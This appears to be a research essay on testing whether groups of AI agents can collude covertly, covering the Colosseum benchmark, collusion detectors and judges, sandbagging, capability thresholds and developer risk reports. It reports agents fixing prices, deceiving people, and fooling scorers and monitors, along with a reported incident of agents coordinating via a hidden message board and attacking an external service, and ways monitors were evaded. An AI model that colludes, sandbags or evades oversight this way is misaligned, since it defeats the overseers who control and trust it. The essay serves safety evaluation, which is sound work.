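*Colosseum* first appeared in February 2026, and a revision later that year covers nineteen models. It gives a team of agents a shared task with an exact score. In one setting, each agent represents a software engineer with particular skills and free hours. The agents talk for a few rounds, and then each claims one job or skips its turn. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs it completes, and falls with the effort they take and with every duplicate claim. In another setting, agents run hospital departments while one more agent distributes scarce supplies. In a third, agents schedule meetings.

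Each agent commits to its choices once and a formula gives the score, so a tester can calculate how well the team could have done. The tester can also calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently, without rerunning the episode.

Some of the agents then receive a second objective, usually to maximise their own combined reward. The framework describes such an agent as if it were maximising

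F_λ = (1 − λ)F_n + λF_c,

where F_n is the team's score, F_c is the coalition's objective, and λ runs from 0 (loyal to the team) to 1 (loyal only to the coalition). The agents never calculate λ. It is the tester's description of how strongly the coalition's aim influences them.

The main measure is regret, the amount by which the team falls short:

regret = F_n(x*) − F_n(x̃),

where x* is the best joint choice and x̃ is what the agents actually chose. Where nobody can calculate the best choice, the result of the same team without a coalition takes its place. Each agent also has a regret of its own, the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. A positive figure means that the members came closer than the outsiders to the best they could have done. It can also rise because the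 outsiders did worse while the members gained nothing, so it should not be the only measure of the coalition's gain.

Finally, another model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

### A small example

Suppose that six agents share a task on which the best possible score is 104. Two of them may form a coalition, and the tester runs the team under three conditions, with these average scores:

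| Condition | Team | The pair | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Coalition without a private channel | 94 | 33 | 61 |
| Coalition with a private channel | 82 | 41 | 41 |

The honest team already has a regret of 4, because agents make mistakes. With a coalition that can talk, regret rises to 22, so the harm to the team is 18. The coalition gains 11, as the pair's total rises from 30 to 41, while the outsiders lose 29.

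Comparing the two coalitions shows that the private channel accounts for 8 of the 11 points the pair gained and 12 of the 18 the team lost. The pair gained the other 3 points without talking privately, perhaps by coordinating tacitly, or perhaps because each member acted selfishly.

A private channel can help honest agents too, so the tester needs a fourth condition in which the pair has the channel but no coalition objective. If the pair then scores 32, the channel adds 2 points through ordinary teamwork, and only 6 of the 8 points come from its use for collusion. *Colosseum* includes this condition but acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more chances to talk. A tester could separate them by giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read.

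None of this proves that the two agents depend on each other. To test whether they do, the tester can give the same objective to agents that believe they have no partner. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports such a test in simulated committees that choose between a fair option and a worse one that some members secretly favour. When those members knew of one another and usually had a private channel, they all voted for the worse option in 41% of episodes. When each believed it was acting alone, they all did so in 43%. The votes therefore show that the agents followed an instruction, but give no sign that having partners helped.

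### What nineteen models did

*Colosseum* distinguishes the λ that a prompt specifies from the λ that the agents' behaviour shows. If agents are told to collude but their behaviour has little effect, the collusion is only attempted, or "on paper". Collusion is unprompted if it appears in the agents' messages or actions without anyone having asked for it.

Attempted collusion can fail because the agents coordinate poorly or because they lack the opportunity. To find out which applied to Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, the researchers let the colluding agents move first, so that no outsider could take the choices they wanted. The pair still gained no significant advantage, although better options were available, so Kimi K2 failed at this task because it lacked the ability.

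To test for unprompted collusion, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it in the same way as the public one, and compared the results with runs without it. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence, since 19 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about a third of the time. When the researchers instructed the pair in the prompt to maximise its joint reward, advantage rose in 15 models. Nineteen coin tosses produce 15 or more heads about 1% of the time.

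Averaged over all nineteen models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51, a statistically reliable increase, but didn't reliably change coalition advantage. The judge found the agents' talk more collusive, but they didn't detectably act on it. GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Because it stood out in the first ten runs, the researchers extended its test to fifty, and its advantage rose by 2.18 points on average. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 7.5 points between runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2.18-point effect requires roughly 75 paired runs, so ten runs per model could easily have missed one.

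The models' styles also differed:

| Model | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | A private channel raised both its coalition advantage and the judge's rating |
| Kimi K2 | Planned to collude when told to, but gained little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrote tersely, and the private channel did not change its rating |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wrote at length, was readier to coordinate, and received a higher rating |
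| Claude Opus 4.6 | Had a low coalition advantage even when told to collude |

Larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones. This may be because they are better at sticking to their assigned task, rather than less able to collude.

In the hospital setting, a coalition's opportunity to do harm depended heavily on whether it included the agent that controlled supplies. With that agent, coalitions trying to damage the whole hospital raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for honest teams. Without it, coalitions of GPT models reached 0.13 to 0.20, and those of Kimi K2 reached only 0.07. When coalitions with the supply agent instead tried to benefit themselves discreetly, they usually gained an advantage while the team's regret stayed within the honest range, so a test that measured only harm to the team would have missed them.

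Colosseum's ordinary agents had no reason of their own to collude, since their instructions rewarded the team's result. Anthropic gave its agents a reason by instructing each to maximise its own profit. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which had the same wholesale cost for all of them. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. But sellers also match prices when they compete, so the tester would need to check whether each seller keeps its price high only because it expects the others to.

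### What the instructions contribute

A test of capability can reasonably ask agents to collude, because the tester wants to know what they can do when they try. The test is flawed, though, if the prompt also does the planning for them. One prompt in *Colosseum* includes a numbered playbook that tells the colluding agents to share information, divide the tasks and keep outsiders away from those tasks. Success with that prompt shows that agents can follow a plan they are given, but doesn't show whether they can devise one.

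The same problem affects tests of detectors. Rose and colleagues trained a detector on agents' internal activations, and it distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But only the colluders had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and declined it. They measured how often a detector rates a random colluder above a random non-colluder, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector built using the published method scored 0.46 when distinguishing colluders from decliners. Their own best detector scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text that the model was processing, because it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction.

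Mohsin and Rahman gave every potential colluder the same invitation and told it that it could choose whether to join. About three-quarters joined. A detector trained on these choices still scored 0.73 when the researchers removed the instruction from both colluders and decliners, so the activations contain some trace of the decision itself.

An agent that chooses freely to collude may still be role-playing, because it may guess from the invitation to conspire what kind of story it is in. One remedy is to train the goal into the model's weights instead of assigning it in a prompt. Mohsin and Rahman also did this, and their detectors still identified the colluders almost perfectly (0.995). However, they trained the models on replies from agents that had been told to collude, so some of the role-play may have remained. Another remedy is to test agents with ordinary tools on realistic work. *Agents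 of Chaos* argues that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

### When agents do less than they could

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In an early example, GPT-4 failed at encryption without a particular tool and succeeded with it. Wording can matter as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused secret tools until the offer contained no warning cues, and Zeng and Rudzicz therefore recommend varying the wording while keeping the tool the same. More forceful prompts do not always work better. In *Colosseum*, a short instruction to maximise the coalition's reward gave Kimi K2 more advantage than instructions that urged it to deceive.

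Limits on reasoning also affect test results. Mohsin and Rahman used a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off and at most 512 tokens per message. The model's 41% success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what current agents could do. Testers who want an upper estimate should try many prompts, allow long reasoning, provide the tools agents would have in practice, and report the best result as well as the average.

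A model might also underperform on purpose, and none of the group tests described here includes a check designed to catch this. Claude Opus 4.6's results show why one is needed. The model gained little in Colosseum even when told to collude, but it persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices in Andon Labs' vending contest. Its low Colosseum score is therefore poor evidence that it can't collude, since it may have been unwilling or the task may have suited it less well.

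A tester can look for deliberate underperformance by giving the same pair of agents the same objective but presenting it as permitted work. In the ticket task, the prompt could describe the two agents as a department that should maximise its results. If they do this well but fail when the prompt calls them a secret coalition, they have the ability and are holding back. Training the model on the task, with rewards for success, is a stronger check. Repeating the test also helps, because a group that hides its ability has to do so every time. If each of ten agents independently holds back in 95% of runs, all ten do so in only about 60%. Copies with a very consistent disposition could all hold back more often.

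Evaluation awareness is a related problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Rose and colleagues told all their agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents colluded anyway. Four of the five detection methods became slightly worse, losing between 0.03 and 0.07 on the same scale, and the fifth improved. This is reassuring about the detectors but is weak evidence of how agents behave when they have a choice, because these agents were told to collude. Being told about a test is also different from recognising one unprompted. *Colosseum* doesn't measure awareness, and relies on realistic settings and random variation to keep it low.

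A direct remedy is to run each test with and without signs that it is a test, and to report the difference. Knowing that it is being tested does not always improve an agent's behaviour. The OpenAI agents tried to fool the scorer because they knew they were taking a test.

### Small groups and short runs

The ticket experiments in Colosseum typically used six agents, and Mohsin and Rahman used three to eight, but the case that Wijk and colleagues investigated involved about 1,200. Results from small groups may not extend to groups of that size, because a group's behaviour can change abruptly as it grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words. One Llama model preferred one word when alone, but groups of six or more favoured the other. For some models and words, the outcome was certain with just two agents,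 while for others chance still played a part in groups of up to about 10,000.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found that it usually weakened as groups grew, though they used older models and meaningless labels. Joint work can also become harder in larger groups. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, older models completed a smaller share of their changes as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. A tester therefore can't assume that larger groups are better or worse at colluding, but can test several sizes, including at least one close to the number of agents the developer will deploy.

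Short runs can miss collusion or record the wrong outcome. Colosseum's agents act only once, and the committees talk for four rounds. The OpenAI agents had a universal cheat within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues, but they didn't attack Hugging Face until more than two days after the board began. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions, one agent locked the others out in some runs with Mythos models, but the agents later undid this and agreed a truce. A test stopped at the lockout would have recorded the opposite result. Testers should continue runs until behaviour settles and report what had happened by each point in time.

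### Judges that misread teamwork

A judge that reads agents' messages has to distinguish collusion from ordinary division of work. *Colosseum* quotes one message from an unprompted private channel, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", that an honest team could also send. *Colosseum* also tested an auditor that read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to everyone, which cut coalition advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4. But the auditor was told to flag any two agents that privately agreed who would take which task, whatever the effect on others, so it would flag many honest pairs too.

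The researchers compared their judge with three people who read the same 36 transcripts. They measured how closely the judge's ranking matched the consensus of two of the people, and how closely the third person's ranking matched that same consensus. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Question | Judge | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents collude? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did they try to tamper with other agents' decisions? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
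| Did they plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The judge did about as well as a person on two of the questions. It seemed to do worse on tampering, but 36 transcripts are too few to establish the difference. People don't agree closely with one another, so human ratings are an imperfect standard.

Detectors that read activations can also mistake honest private coordination for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 76% of agents coordinating privately for honest reasons, compared with 19% of agents with no special instructions. Testers should include honest groups with private channels in every test and report how often the judge or detector flags them.

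Judges can also seem more accurate than they are when they know the outcome. Two language-model judges scored 0.97 when they read the committee discussions together with the votes, but 0.67 when they judged before the vote. At that earlier stage, with a limit of one false alarm per hundred innocent groups, the better judge caught only a quarter of the attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued publicly for the worse option, so the public conversation contained little evidence of collusion. Scoring every attempt before its outcome, including those that fail, prevents judges from getting credit for reading the result.

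## When a system should count as able

A developer might argue that its agents are safe in one respect because they could not carry out a covert joint plan even if they tried. Developers already make such inability arguments about single models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, includes a claim headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". For a group of agents, the argument would run:

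1. A covert joint plan requires certain capabilities, such as agreeing on an action, keeping a secret, holding partners to the plan, dividing the work and dealing with humans.
2. If the system had one of these capabilities, tests would reveal it.
3. The tests show that the system lacks at least one.
4. No partner, tool or larger group would supply what is missing.
5. The system therefore cannot carry out a covert joint plan.

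### Testing the premises

The first premise is too simple, because different plans need different capabilities. Agents that plan on a message board have a lot to keep secret but hardly need to guess one another's choices, whereas agents that coordinate without talking have to guess but have no messages to hide. A missing capability rules out only the plans that depend on it. The developer can reply by listing the ways a plan could work and showing that the system lacks something essential to each, but this takes more work and covers only the plans that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly states a similar assumption in a claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient".

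Tests can also miss a real capability. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview lists several reasons its own tests might. None of the tests used the actual harmful tasks that worried the company, and for most of them Anthropic did not train the model to bring out its best performance. In some tests, the secret was written in the model's instructions, which may make it easier to let slip than a secret the model formed itself. But Anthropic also ran one of the tests on a version of the model trained to refuse less, and that version was no better at hiding what it was doing, so refusals were probably not concealing an ability.

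A failed test lowers the probability that a system is able, by an amount that depends on the test. Let π be the probability before the test that the system has the capability, and s the chance that the test reveals it if so. If a system without the capability always fails, then

P(able, given a failed test) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)].

Suppose the prior probability that a system is able is π = 0.5, and an able system passes the test with probability s = 0.8. A failure then leaves a 17% chance that the system is able. With π = 0.9, perhaps because an earlier model almost passed, the same failure leaves a 64% chance. A tester can estimate s by training a model to have the capability and counting how often the ordinary test reveals it.

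The third premise needs tests that the system fails, and developers are running short of them. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its assessment of the unreleased "Model 2" because it could no longer measure improvements with its most concrete tests. Harder tests would help, but an inability argument can also rest on narrower weaknesses. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview might manage every task its harmful scenarios required, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and repeated attempts. It relied instead on the model's limited ability to act covertly and reliably.

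How much reliability a plan needs depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability a, exposes the agents with probability e, and otherwise fails quietly, so that they can try again. The chance that they succeed before they are exposed is

P(success before exposure) = a / (a + e).

If a is 2% and e is 20%, they succeed about 9% of the time. If e is only 1%, they succeed 67% of the time, although any single attempt still nearly always fails. A test should therefore report how often failures expose the agents as well as how often the agents succeed. In Anthropic's test of its training monitor, Mythos Preview never disguised a known cheat well enough to avoid a severe rating in one attempt, but it did so for about 40% of the known cheats when given repeated attempts and feedback. A group may benefit more from repeated attempts than a single agent,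 because its members can tell one another what failed.

The fourth premise is false for some capabilities and fairly safe to assume for others. If a plan needs an idea that each agent has a 1% chance of finding, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 agents finds it, and that agent can tell the rest. If each agent has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, there is only a 5% chance that all 300 keep it secret. A larger group is more likely to have the knowledge a plan needs but less likely to keep the plan secret, so an argument that a system is unable to carry out a covert plan is strongest when it rests on the difficulty of secrecy.

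Both figures in this reply hold only if the agents behave independently, which copies of one model may not do. The reply is also weaker because a tool or a more capable partner can supply part of what a model lacks. The developer therefore has to test the model with the partners and tools it will have in use, and test again when any of these change.

### What a threshold has to name

"Able to collude" is too vague to serve as a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires a different response. More specific thresholds also lead to disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

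A threshold for covert joint plans has to specify the task, because a group that can divide up a search for software flaws may be unable to repair a plan whose parts depend on one another. It has to specify a group size, because a larger group can be better at one part of a plan and worse at another, as the arithmetic above shows. It also has to specify a duration, because the risk of exposure builds up over time. A group with a 99% chance of staying hidden each day has a 93% chance of lasting a week but only a 40% chance of lasting 90 days. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was more confident that the model could not sustain a long, reliable and hidden effort than that it could not cause harm in a single act.

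Finally, the threshold has to specify who is being deceived. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 tried hard to fool an automated scorer but hardly tried to fool people, so what their conduct shows about ability depends on which of the two the threshold covers. The three thresholds below are in order of increasing severity, and their numbers are only illustrative.

| Threshold | Group and duration | Task | Party deceived | Result that would show it had been crossed |
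|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 copies of one model for a day | Gain a forbidden advantage on a shared task | An automated monitor that reads their messages | The plan succeeds, and the monitor does not flag it, in at least 10% of runs |
| B | 50 agents for two weeks, with new instances replacing old ones | Make a forbidden change to shared code while doing honest work | Staff who review the agents' records | In at least 10% of runs, the change survives and the staff find the group no more suspicious than honest groups |
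| C | 1,000 agents for three months | Keep an unauthorised set of agents running | Investigators who know that something is wrong | In one realistic exercise, some of the agents are still running after the investigators report that they have removed them all |

For each threshold, the tester also has to check that the plan is joint by repeating the runs after telling every agent that its partners have dropped out. Threshold A also requires honest groups for comparison, because a monitor that flags everything would make any group look unable to hide.

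It is much easier to show that a group has crossed a threshold than that it has not. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 independent runs with no successes, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For A this takes 29 days, or one day if the runs are done in parallel. For B it takes 29 two-week exercises with human reviewers, which a large developer could afford but might not repeat for every model. For C, 29 exercises done one after another would take more than seven years. A developer that claims its agents are below C will therefore have to point to a required capability that they lack in smaller tests. The most obvious candidate is the ability to cross B, which the developer can no longer cite once its agents have done so.

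### What the rules and company frameworks contain

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists sources of risk that signatories have to consider for their most capable models. One of these, classed as a propensity, is "colluding" with other AI models or systems. The Code sets no threshold for how well agents would have to collude before a developer must act, and leaves developers to define their own levels of risk.

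OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It mentions collusion with the models that oversee a system as one way of undermining safeguards, but undermining safeguards is among the risks that OpenAI was still studying and had not given thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) covers whether a model understands its situation well enough and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. An agent in a covert plan would need the same abilities, but the framework describes them for a model and doesn't specify a group size.

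Anthropic's August *Risk Report* records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also describes eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. In two of them, a current model helps a later one by leaving hidden flaws in code or altering training data. This could be a joint plan between instances that never run at the same time, if each acts partly because of what it expects the other to do. None of the eight is specifically about collusion, though a "persistent rogue internal deployment" could involve it.

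OpenAI's technical report on the July incident has the most direct wording. The company is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination". This would have covered the message board that responders came across in June. But the rule applies to observed behaviour rather than ability, so a group of agents would not trigger it if they could coordinate covertly but had never tried, or if they had done so unnoticed. OpenAI also plans to expand its training and testing for interactions between agents, but it has not published a level of performance that would change how it uses a model.

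A threshold also has little effect if nothing happens when a model crosses it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when tests are this uncertain, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell in advance what would happen if an inability argument failed.

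### METR's two assessments

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came closest to testing something like threshold C. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that would be hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents internally. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. The last two weaknesses directly affect an agent's ability to keep a plan secret, so METR's conclusion about large deployments is in effect an inability argument.

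On motive, METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR based these findings mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tasks, and gave little weight to benchmarks that measure propensity or to staged demonstrations.

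Some evidence on opportunity comes from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

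That conclusion depends on two things that may not last. Models must still need written reasoning for this kind of work, but UK AISI has since reported that they increasingly solve hard problems without it. Somebody must also recognise and act on what the reasoning contains, and nobody did so for days in July. The July case otherwise fits METR's finding fairly well, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents within about a day of starting to investigate. The commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR also flags a risk of collusion in its report.

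METR's October assessment examined a different claim and relied on much more limited evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They used only the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but made no redactions.

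Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

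Limited capabilities are a less reassuring reason for low risk than good safeguards, because developers are working to remove the limits. Much of Anthropic's case also depends on its first claim, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The company treats the absence of observed covert misbehaviour as evidence that its models are not inclined to it, but that inference works only if the models would be bad at hiding it. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, which would weaken several of its other claims.

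### Once ability is conceded

If a developer can no longer argue that its agents are unable to carry out a covert joint plan, its case has to rest on how often they would try (propensity) and how often their surroundings would let them succeed (opportunity). Suppose it runs groups of agents a million times a year, one group in 100,000 attempts a covert plan, and the surroundings would let one attempt in ten succeed. If the agents are fully capable, the developer should expect ten attempts and one success a year. The chance of at least one success is about 63% if attempts are independent.

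Evidence about propensity has to cover rare events. A few hundred runs without an attempt cannot show that fewer than one group in 100,000 would attempt a plan. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 300,000 such runs, all independent, and runs with copies of one model in similar situations are not independent. The runs also have to resemble real use, because agents that behave well under one set of instructions may not under another.

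An agent that can hide a plan can also hide its tendency to make one. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the possibility that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment's results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks companies report.

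Some evidence about propensity does not depend on how a model behaves in tests. Anthropic searched the tasks used to train Mythos Preview for any that would reward seeking power, and found none that scored highly. Such a search helps even if the model is good at hiding, but it can miss unintended lessons. Anthropic also found that in about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring software, and it does not know how much this affected the model. Developers can also look at earlier models that were too weak to hide much. If those models showed no inclination towards covert plans, a successor trained similarly is probably less inclined towards them, though Anthropic warns that propensities might change suddenly with scale.

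Opportunity is easier to study because the developer can assume the worst about the agents and ask whether they would succeed. People can play the agents' part, as METR's researcher did, so the result does not depend on whether a model is trying. OpenAI also offers retrospective evidence, saying that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But those agents wrote their plans down plainly, so this is weak evidence about agents that could avoid doing so.

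Evidence about opportunity also goes out of date whenever the surroundings change or agents find something new in them. After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed shared credentials and restricted the requests agents could send to the package server. Within three days, the agents had a new message board on the same server. A developer that relies on its agents having no opportunity therefore has to check again after each change to their tools, permissions or shared systems, even if the model stays the same.
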